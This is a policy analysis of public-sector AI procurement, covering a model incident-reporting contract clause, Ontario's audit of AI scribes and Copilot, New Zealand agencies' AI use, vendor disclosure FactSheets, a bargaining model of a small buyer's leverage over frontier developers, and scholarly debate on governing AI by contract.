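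Even the ordinary promise not to train on customer data limits how a developer makes its models. Developers accept this limit in contracts with thousands of customers, so they do not object in principle to binding promises about training. The promise is narrow, many customers demand it, and a developer can keep it without changing its release schedule. A promise to delay a model until it passes a safety test would be a much greater burden.

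### A clause that a buyer could enforce

A buyer that wants a binding promise on developer conduct would do better to ask for something specific than for "responsible development". The illustrative clause below, on incident reporting, refers to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

> **Notice of serious model incidents.** (1) This clause applies if the Developer learns that an unauthorised person has obtained the weights of a model supplied under this contract, or reports a safety or security incident involving that model to any government. (2) The Developer must notify the Agency's security officer within 72 hours of that discovery or report and send a written report within 30 days. (3) The written report must identify the model, describe the incident and the Developer's response, and attach any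 report made to another government, except for material the law forbids the Developer to share. Each year a senior officer of the Developer must certify in writing that the Developer has reported every incident this clause covers. (4) If the Developer misses a deadline or gives a false certificate, the Agency may reduce that year's fees by 10% and may terminate the contract. On termination the Vendor must refund prepaid fees and, if asked, continue the service for up to six months at the same price. The contract's liability cap does not apply to these sums. (5) If the Vendor is not the Developer, the Vendor must give the Agency, before the service begins, the Developer's signed undertaking to comply with (1) to (3).

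Under the second trigger, a developer that reports an incident to US or EU authorities must also tell the customer, so a small government doesn't have to prove that the incident is serious. The 72-hour deadline matches the one Ontario sets for hospitals and schools to report critical cyber incidents. The remedy is a fixed price cut because an agency could rarely prove that late notice had cost it money. The agency may also never learn of an incident that the developer conceals. The annual certificate is meant to discourage this, since a senior officer may hesitate to sign a false statement.

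By design, the clause does not cover dangerous capabilities that a developer discovers in its own tests. A duty to report them to every customer might discourage the developer from looking for them and could spread details that would help an attacker. But without that duty, a developer could find an alarming capability and tell no government, including the agency, without breaching the clause.

A vendor might still refuse the clause for several reasons. Early notice to customers could leak before the developer has fixed the weakness. Police or a foreign government might ask the developer to stay quiet without having the legal power to order it, and the exception in paragraph 3 would not cover that. A written report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Other customers who heard of the clause would ask for the same right. A reseller might be willing to sign but unable to get the developer's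 undertaking. For a small account, the developer's lawyers could cost more than the sale is worth.

The agency could meet some of these objections by accepting a short delay while the developer fixes a weakness, limiting the first notice to one official with a security clearance, or making the price cut subject to the liability cap. It should be more reluctant to give up the fixed deadline, because a phrase like Anthropic's "as quickly as we responsibly can" would be hard to enforce.

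## What audits, released papers and interviews show about buying AI in practice

A condition in a tender or contract protects the public only if somebody checks that the vendor meets it. The best evidence on how well officials check comes from Ontario, where the Auditor General examined the province's use of AI between January and November 2025 and published a special report in May 2026.

The auditor's staff read documents that outsiders almost never see, including the bids in the AI scribe competition, the vendors' supporting evidence and the evaluators' comments. They also interviewed officials at the procurement ministry, the Treasury Board Secretariat and Supply Ontario. Their findings on accuracy come from tests the government had already run, as they did not test any scribes themselves. The government's evaluators had therefore recorded the errors before Supply Ontario approved the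 vendors.

### Errors in the test notes

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Each bidder ran them through its AI scribe and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, a provincial agency, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

All 20 of the vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve had submitted notes with errors:

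- 9 scribes invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found"
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six of them did so in both

These figures are counts of vendors whose products made errors, so they do not mean that 60% of the notes in Ontario's clinics name the wrong drug. Each vendor took only two tests, and the auditor did not compare the results with notes that doctors write unaided. The products are also old for this field, because the vendor list began in April 2025 and developers have released much stronger models since then.

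The tests may have been too easy in one respect, because vendors generated the notes in their own offices instead of in front of the evaluators. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

### How an inaccurate scribe could beat an accurate one

Bidders could earn up to 4% of the points for accurate notes and up to 30% for a presence in Ontario. The presence score came from seven questions about matters such as local partnerships, ownership and the location of the vendor's headquarters. Each question was worth almost 23 points on average, more than the whole accuracy test.

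A hypothetical Bidder A is based in Ontario and gets full marks for presence, but its notes are useless. Bidder B, also hypothetical, writes perfect notes but gets only about half the points for presence. Both score 257 on everything else, which is the average for the vendors that Supply Ontario approved.

| Criterion | Maximum | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 159 | 80 |
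| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Everything else | 351 | 257 | 257 |
| Total | 530 | 416 | 357 |
| Result (pass mark 371) | | Approved | Rejected |

Bidder A passes by 45 points and Bidder B fails by 14. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed a perfect score on everything else, because 530 minus 159 leaves exactly the 371 points needed to pass. Losing even one point for asking to change the standard contract would have made it fail.

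The scoring allowed this outcome, but the example doesn't show that it happened. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy and 136 out of 159 for presence, but the auditor did not publish individual scores. It may be that no approved vendor scored zero for accuracy and no excellent foreign scribe was rejected. Bidder A would also have had to declare, before the scoring began, that its product generated comprehensive notes.

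Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give security and accuracy more weight, arguing that the existing weights were appropriate alongside the mandatory requirements. That argument is weaker because vendors only had to attest that they met those requirements, and nobody verified that they did.

Supply Ontario did accept minimum scores, but while a minimum for accuracy would have kept Bidder A out, Bidder B would still have failed. If Supply Ontario had also moved 60 points from presence to accuracy, and both bidders had performed as they did, Bidder B would have passed with 387 points and Bidder A would have failed with 356. Supply Ontario may not set a minimum for accuracy at all, since its reply says the new thresholds are meant to emphasise security and privacy controls and does not mention accuracy.

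Buyers use the points in a competition to tell vendors what they want. Ontario gave about eight times as many points for having an office in the province as for producing accurate notes, though a government may reasonably want to buy from local companies.

### Taking the vendor's word

Supply Ontario asked bidders for security documents or a date by which they could provide them. All 20 approved vendors declared that they kept the necessary documents. Eleven sent no outside audit report or certificate, and five sent neither a threat assessment nor a privacy assessment.

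The evaluators checked some of the documents they did receive only lightly. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor describes whether a company's security and privacy controls work as intended. The evaluators checked whether this report came on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether the controls covered the risks of AI. Vendors also had to describe their processes for addressing bias, but did not have to supply test results.

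The evaluators also accepted each vendor's confirmation that it processed and stored data in Canada, without asking for evidence. Officials therefore had a written promise but could not tell from it where the data was actually held.

Supply Ontario's current scribe contracts now require a SOC 2 report every year. For future software purchases, it promised only to assess making such reports mandatory "where feasible", so it could still accept a bid without one. It also agreed with the recommendation on live demonstrations, but said only that it would "consider" using them.

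### Whether doctors will catch the errors

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose while officials were testing the scribes. He said the products were "not actually in operational use with doctors" at that stage, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He also said medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026).

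Crawford was right that the auditor had no evidence of errors in real consultations, but a test before purchase is meant to predict how a product will perform afterwards. Supply Ontario approved all 20 vendors after seeing these results, and the auditor does not report that any had to fix the errors first.

The minister's point about review depends on busy doctors reading every note closely. OntarioMD tells them to do this in its guidelines, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding that step, which is relatively simple to build. Supply Ontario said it would work with vendors to determine whether it was feasible in future purchases.

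In April 2025, the National Health Service in England told its organisations to use only AI scribes that had been assessed for safety and registered with the British medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Buyers there can rely on an existing system of medical regulation. Ontario's purchasing agency had to do most of this work itself, for a market that was growing quickly. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's account of a June meeting at which the auditor spoke, calls scribes a "rapidly scaling use case".

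The findings on scribes are evidence about Ontario as a buyer but reveal very little about frontier developers. Companies often build scribes on general-purpose models, but the auditor does not say which models these vendors used. A wrong drug name could come from the speech recognition, the language model or the vendor's instructions to the model.

### A data promise that depended on the browser

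The auditor's findings on Microsoft Copilot Chat are more directly relevant to the frontier companies. Ontario's version has a feature that deletes conversations after a certain time, stops Microsoft from viewing them and keeps them out of model training. The feature turns on automatically when staff use Microsoft's browser, Edge, because they are already signed in to their government accounts. If they open Copilot Chat in Chrome or Firefox without signing in, they can lose the protection.

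Ontario had obtained a sensible data commitment from a very large vendor, but its staff could bypass it by accident. The auditor recommended blocking Copilot Chat on other browsers, and the ministry said it was evaluating its options.

Many staff were using other products anyway. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 of them visited roughly 400 AI websites, some of which had nothing to do with work. Microsoft's Defender security software scored 244 of these sites five or less out of ten, which the auditor treated as unsafe. Ontario was relying on one AI vendor to rate websites that presumably included its competitors'. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not what they uploaded. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had taken its course on responsible use.

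The ministry says that it has since blocked high-risk sites and that about 23,000 staff now use Copilot Chat each month. The auditor has not verified either statement and plans to revisit both in a follow-up after two years.

The ministry also responded to criticism of its identity-checking service. The vendor had tested the service on a group it called too small, and a later test of the service's defences against impostors included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry now says it has tested the service with a more diverse group of users as part of a phased launch, and that people can prove their identity in person instead. Both steps are useful, and the ministry could take them without any commitment from the vendor.

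### How New Zealand's business ministry dropped its AI policy

In New Zealand, much of the evidence comes from papers that agencies released under the Official Information Act 1982, which lets anyone in the country ask for information the government holds. These papers are authentic, but they are released slowly and cover only what someone requested. The business ministry, MBIE, took more than 100 working days to answer the request that produced the most revealing set, about five times as long as it should have.

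Pennington described those papers on 4 December 2026. Around May 2025, MBIE's internal AI council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, produced a draft. Staff and their union made almost 90 submissions during a consultation over the summer holidays. They raised concerns about how the ministry would assess risks and approve tools, what training staff would get, and the lack of attention to Māori control over Māori data.

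In March 2026 MBIE abandoned the policy without telling its staff. It said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. This approach has some merit, because AI now comes inside ordinary office software and a separate policy could duplicate rules that already cover security and privacy. But submitters had asked how those processes would deal with AI and got no answer. The ministry also oversees government purchasing, so other agencies might have looked to its policy as a model.

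The same month, MBIE tried using Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. Templer and Jackson's *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes* describes the trial, which the ministry ran with Victoria University of Wellington. The team tested three ways of instructing Copilot on 30 cases, chose the best one and gave it to seven people. Four also had supporting material, such as earlier letters and policy documents. Experts and managers scored the drafts out of 30 for qualities such as accuracy, tone and completeness.

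For simple letters, participants with supporting material averaged about 28 points, and those without it averaged 18. For difficult letters, the averages were 24 and 23. Templer and Jackson conclude that supporting material was the key to good drafts, which is plausible for simple letters given the size of the gap. But the study had only seven participants, so some of the difference could come from who was in which group. The published scores do not include letters written without AI, and the reported time savings of four to ten times are anecdotal.

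Copilot produced invented content during the trial, according to the assessment that Pennington saw. Most staff who reviewed the drafts accepted the first version or made only minor edits. According to the assessment, this increased the risk of invented content reaching the final letter, though the ministry's later review reduced that risk.

This bears on both the Ontario minister's argument and the contracts. A government that accepts developers' standard terms relies on its own staff to notice errors, but in the one small trial here, staff mostly changed very little.

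The trial's recommendations include a compulsory sign-off with a checklist, a governance framework, and wider use of AI across the ministry. A longer-term recommendation is to test an open-source model run on MBIE's own computers, which would reduce its dependence on Microsoft. The ministry told Pennington that the recommendations were not its own and did not say whether it had accepted them. It has since begun early work on AI agents that would handle more of the process.

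### The Algorithm Charter's missing assessments

New Zealand was early to write down how its agencies should use algorithms. In the Algorithm Charter, agencies voluntarily committed to principles such as explaining their decisions and keeping people in charge of them. In December 2023 the government added a toolkit with two forms. Agencies use a short threshold assessment to decide whether a system matters enough to review closely, and an impact assessment to do the review.

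Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) report in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* that no agency had published a completed impact assessment by March 2026. They searched the website of every agency that had signed the Charter and found that only one, the Ministry of Justice, had its own agency-wide list of algorithms. They also sorted the recommendations that an outside review made after the Charter's first year into seven groups. They judged that the government had completed two, that two had moved forward mainly through other people's efforts, and that three showed no public progress. One of those three was a register of algorithms, which officials now promise by 2027.

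A search of websites can only find what agencies publish, and some may have completed the forms without publishing them. But an unpublished assessment doesn't help the next agency that wants to buy the same product, which has to ask the vendor the same questions again. Bocacao, who made the criticism, works at ACC, the government's accident insurer, and so is familiar with how agencies operate.

At least one AI project did complete some sort of assessment. Whitman, Atkinson and Garland filled in Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template for the pilot of GovGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about government information. The completed form became public through an information request. A vendor's template can include good questions about a system's users and possible harms, but it is less likely to include one about whether the agency could do without the vendor.

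Other agencies decided they did not need an assessment. The Social Investment Agency (SIA, 2025) told a requester that it had done neither a cloud risk assessment nor a privacy assessment for any of its approved AI tools, reasoning that its policy bars staff from entering confidential information into them. That reasoning holds as long as staff follow the policy, but Ontario's experience suggests that an agency may not know if they don't. An agency that skips the assessment also loses a chance to ask the vendor for documents.

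Agencies face more of these decisions as they approve more products. In November 2025, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) listed five approved tools, each from a different company with its own terms: Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and Napkin AI.

Bocacao and colleagues do not want a new statute for government AI because, they argue, the Official Information Act already gives people a right to the reasons for a decision that affects them personally. They say an approximate explanation made up afterwards does not satisfy that right, so an agency breaks the law if it lets an unexplainable model make such a decision, though it may use the same model for other work. If they are right, a New Zealand buyer can tell a vendor that the law, and not just the agency's preference, requires a faithful explanation, which is a stronger argument than its guidance suggests. The argument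 would not help with a tool that only drafts emails, and no contract term can make a model explainable if its developer doesn't know how.

### What the public knows about Paerata

Paerata is an AI tool that New Zealand's Treasury built with the shared services group for the central agencies. It runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the Treasury made it available to government departments in May 2024, according to RNZ (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) planned to use it to draft the short citations that accompany national honours. Because nominations contain personal information and sometimes health details, this use required an exemption, which the Cabinet secretary signed in July 2025.

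According to B2B News (2026), Paerata does not learn from what users enter, keep personal data or share information outside the department. DPMC had not used it for the 2026 New Year honours because staff had written most of the citations before the exemption was granted.

Little else about the tool is public. Albert, in *New Zealand is using AI to take minutes and draft honours citations*, complains that all public knowledge of Paerata comes from information requests and that no government website documents it. Internal documents do exist, since guidance that DPMC (2025) released refers to tips for writing Paerata prompts. In 2025 a member of the public asked whether Paerata was a "re-badged existing LLM", meaning someone else's language model under a new name, and DPMC (2025) passed the question to the Treasury. Albert's 2026 column does not name the model either.

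The name of the model matters for judging what the government has secured. If the Treasury rents a model through Azure, Microsoft's terms would probably govern the data, and the agreement wouldn't cover the developer's conduct. If the Treasury runs an open model itself, no developer can withdraw it, but none has promised the Treasury anything about safety. The public can't tell which arrangement Paerata uses.

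The same reply says that DPMC's templates for formal briefings have no box for recording AI use. Staff are supposed to keep a person involved whenever they use AI. The department has meanwhile expanded its use of AI quickly. In a memo of 6 May 2026, DPMC (2026) told the prime minister that it was pursuing "muscular adoption" of AI and had put a basic version of Copilot on every desktop.

Information requests are a poor way to find out which AI tools a government uses. In 2026 someone requested a list of the generative AI tools in use or on order across the public service, and any completed impact assessments. The Public Service Commission's *Official Information Request* (2026) records that the Department of Internal Affairs, which leads digital policy, had transferred the request to the Commission. A buyer without such a list to hand will find it hard to approach a vendor on behalf of the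 whole government.

### What vendors write when agencies ask

American agencies that use the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet ask each vendor the same 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected and studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

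Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation separately scored each FactSheet on a published scale from one (little or no relevant information) to three (substantive information), then resolved their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor said only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

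Twenty-one of the 39 vendors gave no performance results. Most of these named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing", without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so an agency could not compare two products by their FactSheets.

In the interviews, vendors explained why. The Coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors saw theirs as an advertisement. They also worried that competitors would learn their methods. One pointed out that anyone can obtain documents from American governments through freedom of information law, and another called its methods "our edge". Small companies without many lawyers felt this risk most.

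Some buyers did not press vendors very hard for details. A city finance specialist told the researchers that they didn't care how the product worked, only how it solved the problem. Other buyers did want details, particularly about training data. The Coalition's reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, and a vendor can complete one with vague answers.

Even a good answer may not help an agency that lacks the staff to interpret it. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, an earlier study of American city employees by Johnson and other researchers, found that officials struggled to interpret vendors' answers on forms of this kind. Because purchasing staff may lack the technical knowledge to judge vendors' claims, Kuehnert and colleagues had experts score the FactSheets. They also cite an older study by Brauneis and Goodman,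 which used open-records requests to 42 American agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic information about their own AI systems, including what data developers had used to train them.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation, not an evaluation. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect answers but kept working with the agency to improve them, because it trusted that the questions were not a trap. The researchers advise the Coalition not to base a planned quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and direct testing.

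That advice is sensible but expensive for the small agencies the FactSheet was meant to help. A cheaper change would be to publish only some of the answers. An agency could ask for test results in confidence before it signs, and make the contract depend on them. Vendors might still have some worries, because freedom of information law might force some disclosure. The study cannot show how much more they would reveal, because all 39 FactSheets came from the same voluntary scheme.

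### Vendors that do not know the answer

Some vendors left questions unanswered because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and did not know what data the developer had used, what licences covered that data or how the model worked internally. They told Kuehnert and colleagues that they were unable, rather than unwilling, to disclose this information. Some used the FactSheet to explain where their own responsibility ended.

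This is the flow-down problem from the vendor's side. A ten-person company is a minor customer of the developer, so if the question were compulsory, the company would either guess or refuse to answer.

Several participants proposed adding standard entries for commonly used models because, as one said, "everyone is using GPT". This could save vendors a lot of repeated work. The Coalition could also put each question once to the few developers that know the answer, instead of to hundreds of vendors, and share the replies with every member agency. The developers might well decline to answer, but the agencies would then know which ones had refused.

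The study did not include those developers. The largest vendor interviewed had between 51 and 200 staff, and all interviewees came from organisations involved with the Coalition or from agencies evaluating or using AI. The researchers also volunteered in the Coalition, which gave them good access and perhaps some sympathy for its aims. Their interviews are good evidence of why small vendors say so little, but not of what OpenAI or Anthropic would tell a government that asked directly.

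### Who could see a negotiation with a developer

An auditor is in the best position to find out whether a small government has ever changed a frontier company's terms. Ontario's auditor could compare the first draft of an agreement with the signed version and ask officials what they gave up while negotiating. The 2026 report describes the data protections in the province's agreement with Microsoft but does not say whether officials had to negotiate for them or whether Microsoft offers them to every business customer.

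A journalist in New Zealand could request the same papers, but an agency may withhold commercially sensitive parts, and the Act does not cover a developer's own files. Interviewers can ask both sides about their motives if the negotiators are willing to talk, but they would still need the drafts to check whether the answers were true.

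## When a small buyer can move a large seller: bargaining theory and trade law

There is no public record of a small government negotiating new safety terms with a frontier developer, so this section uses a simple bargaining model to estimate which conditions such a buyer could realistically win. Trade treaties also limit what governments may ask for, although they leave governments more freedom when buying than when making laws.

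### The seller's calculation and the buyer's threat

Suppose a government asks a developer for a new condition, such as prompt notice of security incidents. Agreeing has two costs for the developer. It has to comply, and it sets a precedent, since other customers may hear of the condition and want it too. Agreeing can also pay off in two ways. The developer keeps the profit margin on a sale it might have lost, and it may gain by offering the condition to other customers. It should agree when:

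> chance of losing the sale × margin on the sale + gain from other customers > cost of complying + cost of the precedent

If the developer expects the government to sign anyway, it sees no risk of losing the sale, so the size of the contract is irrelevant. A threat to leave is credible only if the government could accept the next-best product.

Suppose a ministry values its preferred model at US$10 million a year. A rival offers the condition the ministry wants, but its model is otherwise worth only US$9 million to the ministry, and switching would cost US$2 million. The ministry will therefore switch only if the condition is worth more than US$3 million to it. If switching cost US$200,000, the condition would need to be worth more than US$1.2 million.

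A ministry's threats are least credible when the condition concerns the developer's conduct, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the ministry. A negotiator for the whole government could count the benefit to the country, but not the larger benefit to people in other countries.

### New Zealand's account with Microsoft

The largest software account for which New Zealand has published figures is with Microsoft. The Department of Internal Affairs (2025) told a requester that 158 agencies spent NZ$286.9 million (about US$175 million at the time) with the company under the central agreement in 2023/24. That was roughly 0.07% of Microsoft's revenue over the same 12 months, which was about US$245 billion. The share is an estimate because resellers may have kept some of the money and the spending figure omits purchases outside the central agreement.

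Microsoft would presumably still want to keep the US$175 million a year, but New Zealand could not easily leave. An agency that keeps its email, documents and staff logins with Microsoft cannot credibly threaten to move them all over one clause about AI. Spending under the agreement more than doubled in three years, from NZ$133.7 million in 2020/21, while the number of agencies rose only from 153 to 158. Average spending per agency rose from about NZ$0.9 million to NZ$1.8 million. By comparison, agencies spent NZ$15 million with Amazon Web Services under its agreement in 2023/24.

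The government's buying arrangements weaken the threat further. The Department of Internal Affairs said it used the government's purchasing power "as a single unified entity", but it also said that each agency decides what to buy and from whom. Central officials can therefore negotiate a price for all agencies, but they can't promise a seller that the agencies will buy from it or threaten that they will go elsewhere.

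New Zealand can more plausibly threaten to withhold new spending, although much less money is at stake. An agency that has to keep Microsoft's office software can still decline to add Copilot to it.

### What US$23 million a year could buy

In October 2026, RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) put New Zealand's core public service at 64,500 people. If the government bought each of them a US$30-a-month AI subscription from a frontier developer, it would pay about US$23 million a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at US$100 billion by July 2026. New Zealand's purchase would be roughly 0.02% of that revenue.

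Assuming half of the US$23 million is margin, the developer would lose US$11.6 million a year if the sale ended. If it is certain that a refusal would end the sale, it should accept conditions that cost up to that amount. If it sees only a 20% chance of losing the sale, its limit is US$2.3 million.

The table applies those limits to six conditions and leaves out any gain from other customers. The costs, in millions of US dollars a year, are invented, so the ranking matters more than the exact amounts.

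| Condition | Complying | Precedent | Total | 20% chance of losing the sale | Certain to lose the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the government's data | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Copies of incident reports already sent to other governments | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Six months' notice before retiring a model | 2 | 4 | 6 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Yearly outside audit of laboratory security | 15 | 0 | 15 | Refuses | Refuses |
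| One-month delay to a new model for more safety tests | 104 | 0 | 104 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Unlimited liability | 0.2 | 500 | 500 | Refuses | Refuses |

The first condition requires nothing new from large developers because they already offer it to business customers. The second requires little extra work because the developer has already written the reports. The buyer could get six months' notice only if the developer thought refusing would probably end the sale.

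Delaying a release costs the developer revenue across its whole business. Suppose its revenue is US$50 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 5%, or US$2.5 billion. Waiting a month would cost about US$208 million in revenue and US$104 million in margin, which is nine times the margin on New Zealand's account. The developer might also lose customers to a rival that released first.

A demand for unlimited liability fails because of the precedent it would set. If the term cost the developer 1% of the value of each contract, the developer would lose only about US$230,000 on New Zealand's contract, but US$500 million a year if every other customer won the same term.

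A buyer of this size can therefore still get data commitments and narrow duties to share information that already exists. It can also get a supply commitment if it is able to walk away from the deal. The developer would refuse to change how it secures or releases its models unless something other than this one sale made the change worthwhile.

### How a small buyer can improve its position

A small buyer can generally improve these odds most easily by asking for things that the developer has to do only once, since these cost the same whether one customer wants them or a thousand do. Once an outside firm has audited a developer, for example, the developer can send the report to a second government for almost nothing. Unlimited liability, by contrast, costs the developer more with every customer who gets it.

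Such conditions are also well suited to pooled purchasing. One account of New Zealand's size would not be enough to secure the US$15 million audit, but two would be if the developer was certain it would lose both by refusing. If the chance of losing each account were 20%, it would take seven. New Zealand could do some of this pooling domestically, since Health New Zealand's 80,000 employees are separate from the core public service. Including them would bring the illustrative purchase to US$52 million.

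The governments already discussed would have more leverage if they bought jointly. Singapore's public sector employs about 150,000 people and Ontario's public service 55,000. Together with New Zealand's core public service, they would pay about US$97 million a year at the same price. They could get the audit if the developer thought it had a 31% chance of losing all three as customers, but they still could not get a month's delay.

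Some evidence suggests that pooling works for modest requests. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) reports that members of the GovAI Coalition struggled to get vendors to complete its fact sheet when they asked alone, and had more success as a group.

Sharma and Adler note that American state and local governments spent about US$1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice the federal total. That figure overstates these governments' leverage over AI companies because it includes spending on things like road building, which a city can't use to put pressure on OpenAI. Sharma and Adler acknowledge that nobody has fully tested whether the Coalition can match the power of the large vendors.

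Replaceable models, such as those behind Singapore's Pair Chat, make the threat to leave more credible, provided that a rival will accept the condition.

Competition can also work against safety, because it gives buyers more of what they ask for, and some very large buyers ask for fewer restrictions. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that at least one competitor would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

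Reputation could matter more than the sale. Suppose the outside audit also helped the developer win bank customers worth US$10 million a year in margin. The audit's net cost would fall to US$5 million, and New Zealand could secure the audit if the developer saw more than a 43% chance of losing the sale. A small government known for careful buying might therefore get more than its budget suggests, especially from a developer that wants to sell to other governments. The public can also apply reputational pressure. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's March 2026 amendments to its Pentagon agreement to a backlash from users and technology workers, not to any formal legal review.

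Finally, a government can put a law behind its demand. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength by being unable to give way. Quebec's officials have this advantage when they ask for a privacy clause required by law. The law may also weaken the precedent, because the vendor can tell other customers that it agreed only where it had to. In the table, a law can move a buyer from the 20% column to the last one. It can't make the developer accept a condition that costs more than the sale is worth. If the developer refuses and the law allows no exceptions, the government has to do without the product.

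Governments can also weaken their own bargaining position. RNZ reports that New Zealand plans to cut its core public service to 55,000 by 2029, partly by using much more AI. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, has publicly criticised the service's "dangerously slow take-up" of digital technology. Developers can see from these public statements that the government is eager to adopt their products. Once a government has cut the staff whose work a model is supposed to do, it will also find it harder to threaten to stop using the model.

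### The argument over governing by contract

Scholars disagree about whether governments should rely on contracts to govern AI. They disagree partly about bargaining power, but also about who should decide how AI is governed and what happens when a vendor breaches its contract.

Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, argue that governments can plan ahead and use contracts to require contractors to make information available for oversight. Governments have to explain and defend their decisions, but contractors often claim that the details of an AI system are trade secrets. They also describe procurement as a form of "soft law", standards that influence behaviour without binding everyone. Vendors would have to adapt to the government's standards, and their example could spread good practice through the industry.

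Buyers want a good condition to spread, but in the bargaining model, a seller may resist it because other customers could then ask for the same. A developer has reason to offer a condition widely if it becomes cheaper or more attractive as more customers receive it, as an audit report might. But if the condition costs more with each customer, the developer has reason to refuse even a tiny government that asks first.

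The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden offers a broader defence of using purchases for social ends. In *Buying Social Justice* (2007), he studied how governments have used public contracts to promote equality, acting as customers and regulators at once. He calls this practice linkage, and argued that it can be legitimate and that European and world trade rules can accommodate it if governments design it with care. On this view, a government can openly want safe AI for reasons beyond getting better letters, and may refuse to spend public money on a company whose conduct endangers people.

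This is a good answer to the objection that a purchasing officer should care only about price and quality. But equality conditions often build on discrimination law that already applies to the contractor, and many contractors depend on government work. A frontier developer may face no comparable law on safety tests and can do without a small government's money.

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, share the concern about secrecy but doubt that ordinary purchasing is the remedy. Their main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether someone would reoffend. The software took account of gender, but the courts could not establish how, even after a case reached the state's supreme court. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about how the software should use gender, and concluded that the state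 had left the choice to the vendor.

They argue that such choices are public policy, so agencies should make them through policymaking procedures, with expert advice, public participation and recorded reasons. They also favour "contestable design", in which a system shows the values built into it and lets people challenge them. An agency could still use contracts to require this kind of design from its vendors, but it would first have to decide in public what it wanted.

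Purchasing law does little to encourage agencies to ask for safety tests. As Mulligan and Bamberger explain, American law generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract award. A company can complain that a safety test was unfair, but a member of the public usually cannot complain that the agency didn't ask for one.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government contracts, is more sceptical of what she calls "regulation by contract". She objects that contracts bind only the parties that signed them and lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. Enforcement usually comes too late, since a dispute may end in a payment long after the harm. Ending the contract stops future use but does not undo harm already done.

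Tillipman was writing about American military contracts, which Congress could regulate by law instead. Legislation is a weaker alternative for a small country, because its statute might not influence a developer abroad either. But her point about accountability applies fully to New Zealand, where the public cannot read the AI terms in the central agreement with Microsoft.

Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, examines a clause proposed by the US government's main civilian purchasing agency. She would keep its limits on data use, along with testing rights, disclosure, incident reporting, managed changes and the ability to move to another vendor. She calls these governance, and objects to what she calls control, where the buyer dictates how a vendor builds and runs its product. Under this distinction, requiring a developer to change how it trains its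 models would probably count as control, but requiring notice of a security breach would not.

She also calls flow-down a "David and Goliath problem", because the draft clause would make a small company selling a tool built on Claude responsible for whether Anthropic complied. Demanding terms can also drive out smaller vendors, while the largest ones absorb the cost or negotiate exceptions. In the bargaining model, that would leave the buyer with fewer competing sellers and make its next threat less credible.

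Tillipman notes that US federal contracts are only a small fraction of the leading AI companies' commercial revenue, and considers it an open question whether the companies would accept the clause's ownership terms. New Zealand's government is a much smaller buyer, so it can rely even less on its size to secure such terms.

Albert Sanchez-Graells doubts that most public buyers could write good AI conditions even if vendors would accept them. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he calls an early version of the European clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". The clauses required a system to be sufficiently transparent, for example, but left the buyer to decide what that meant. An inexperienced buyer would either cite an industry standard or ask the vendor for a proposal, and either way would become a "rule-taker".

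Sanchez-Graells would give an independent authority the power to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards they rely on. This would give the buyer's demands legal backing and concentrate expertise in one place. But it would be expensive for a small jurisdiction, and an agency could lose access to a useful product if the authority and the developer could not agree.

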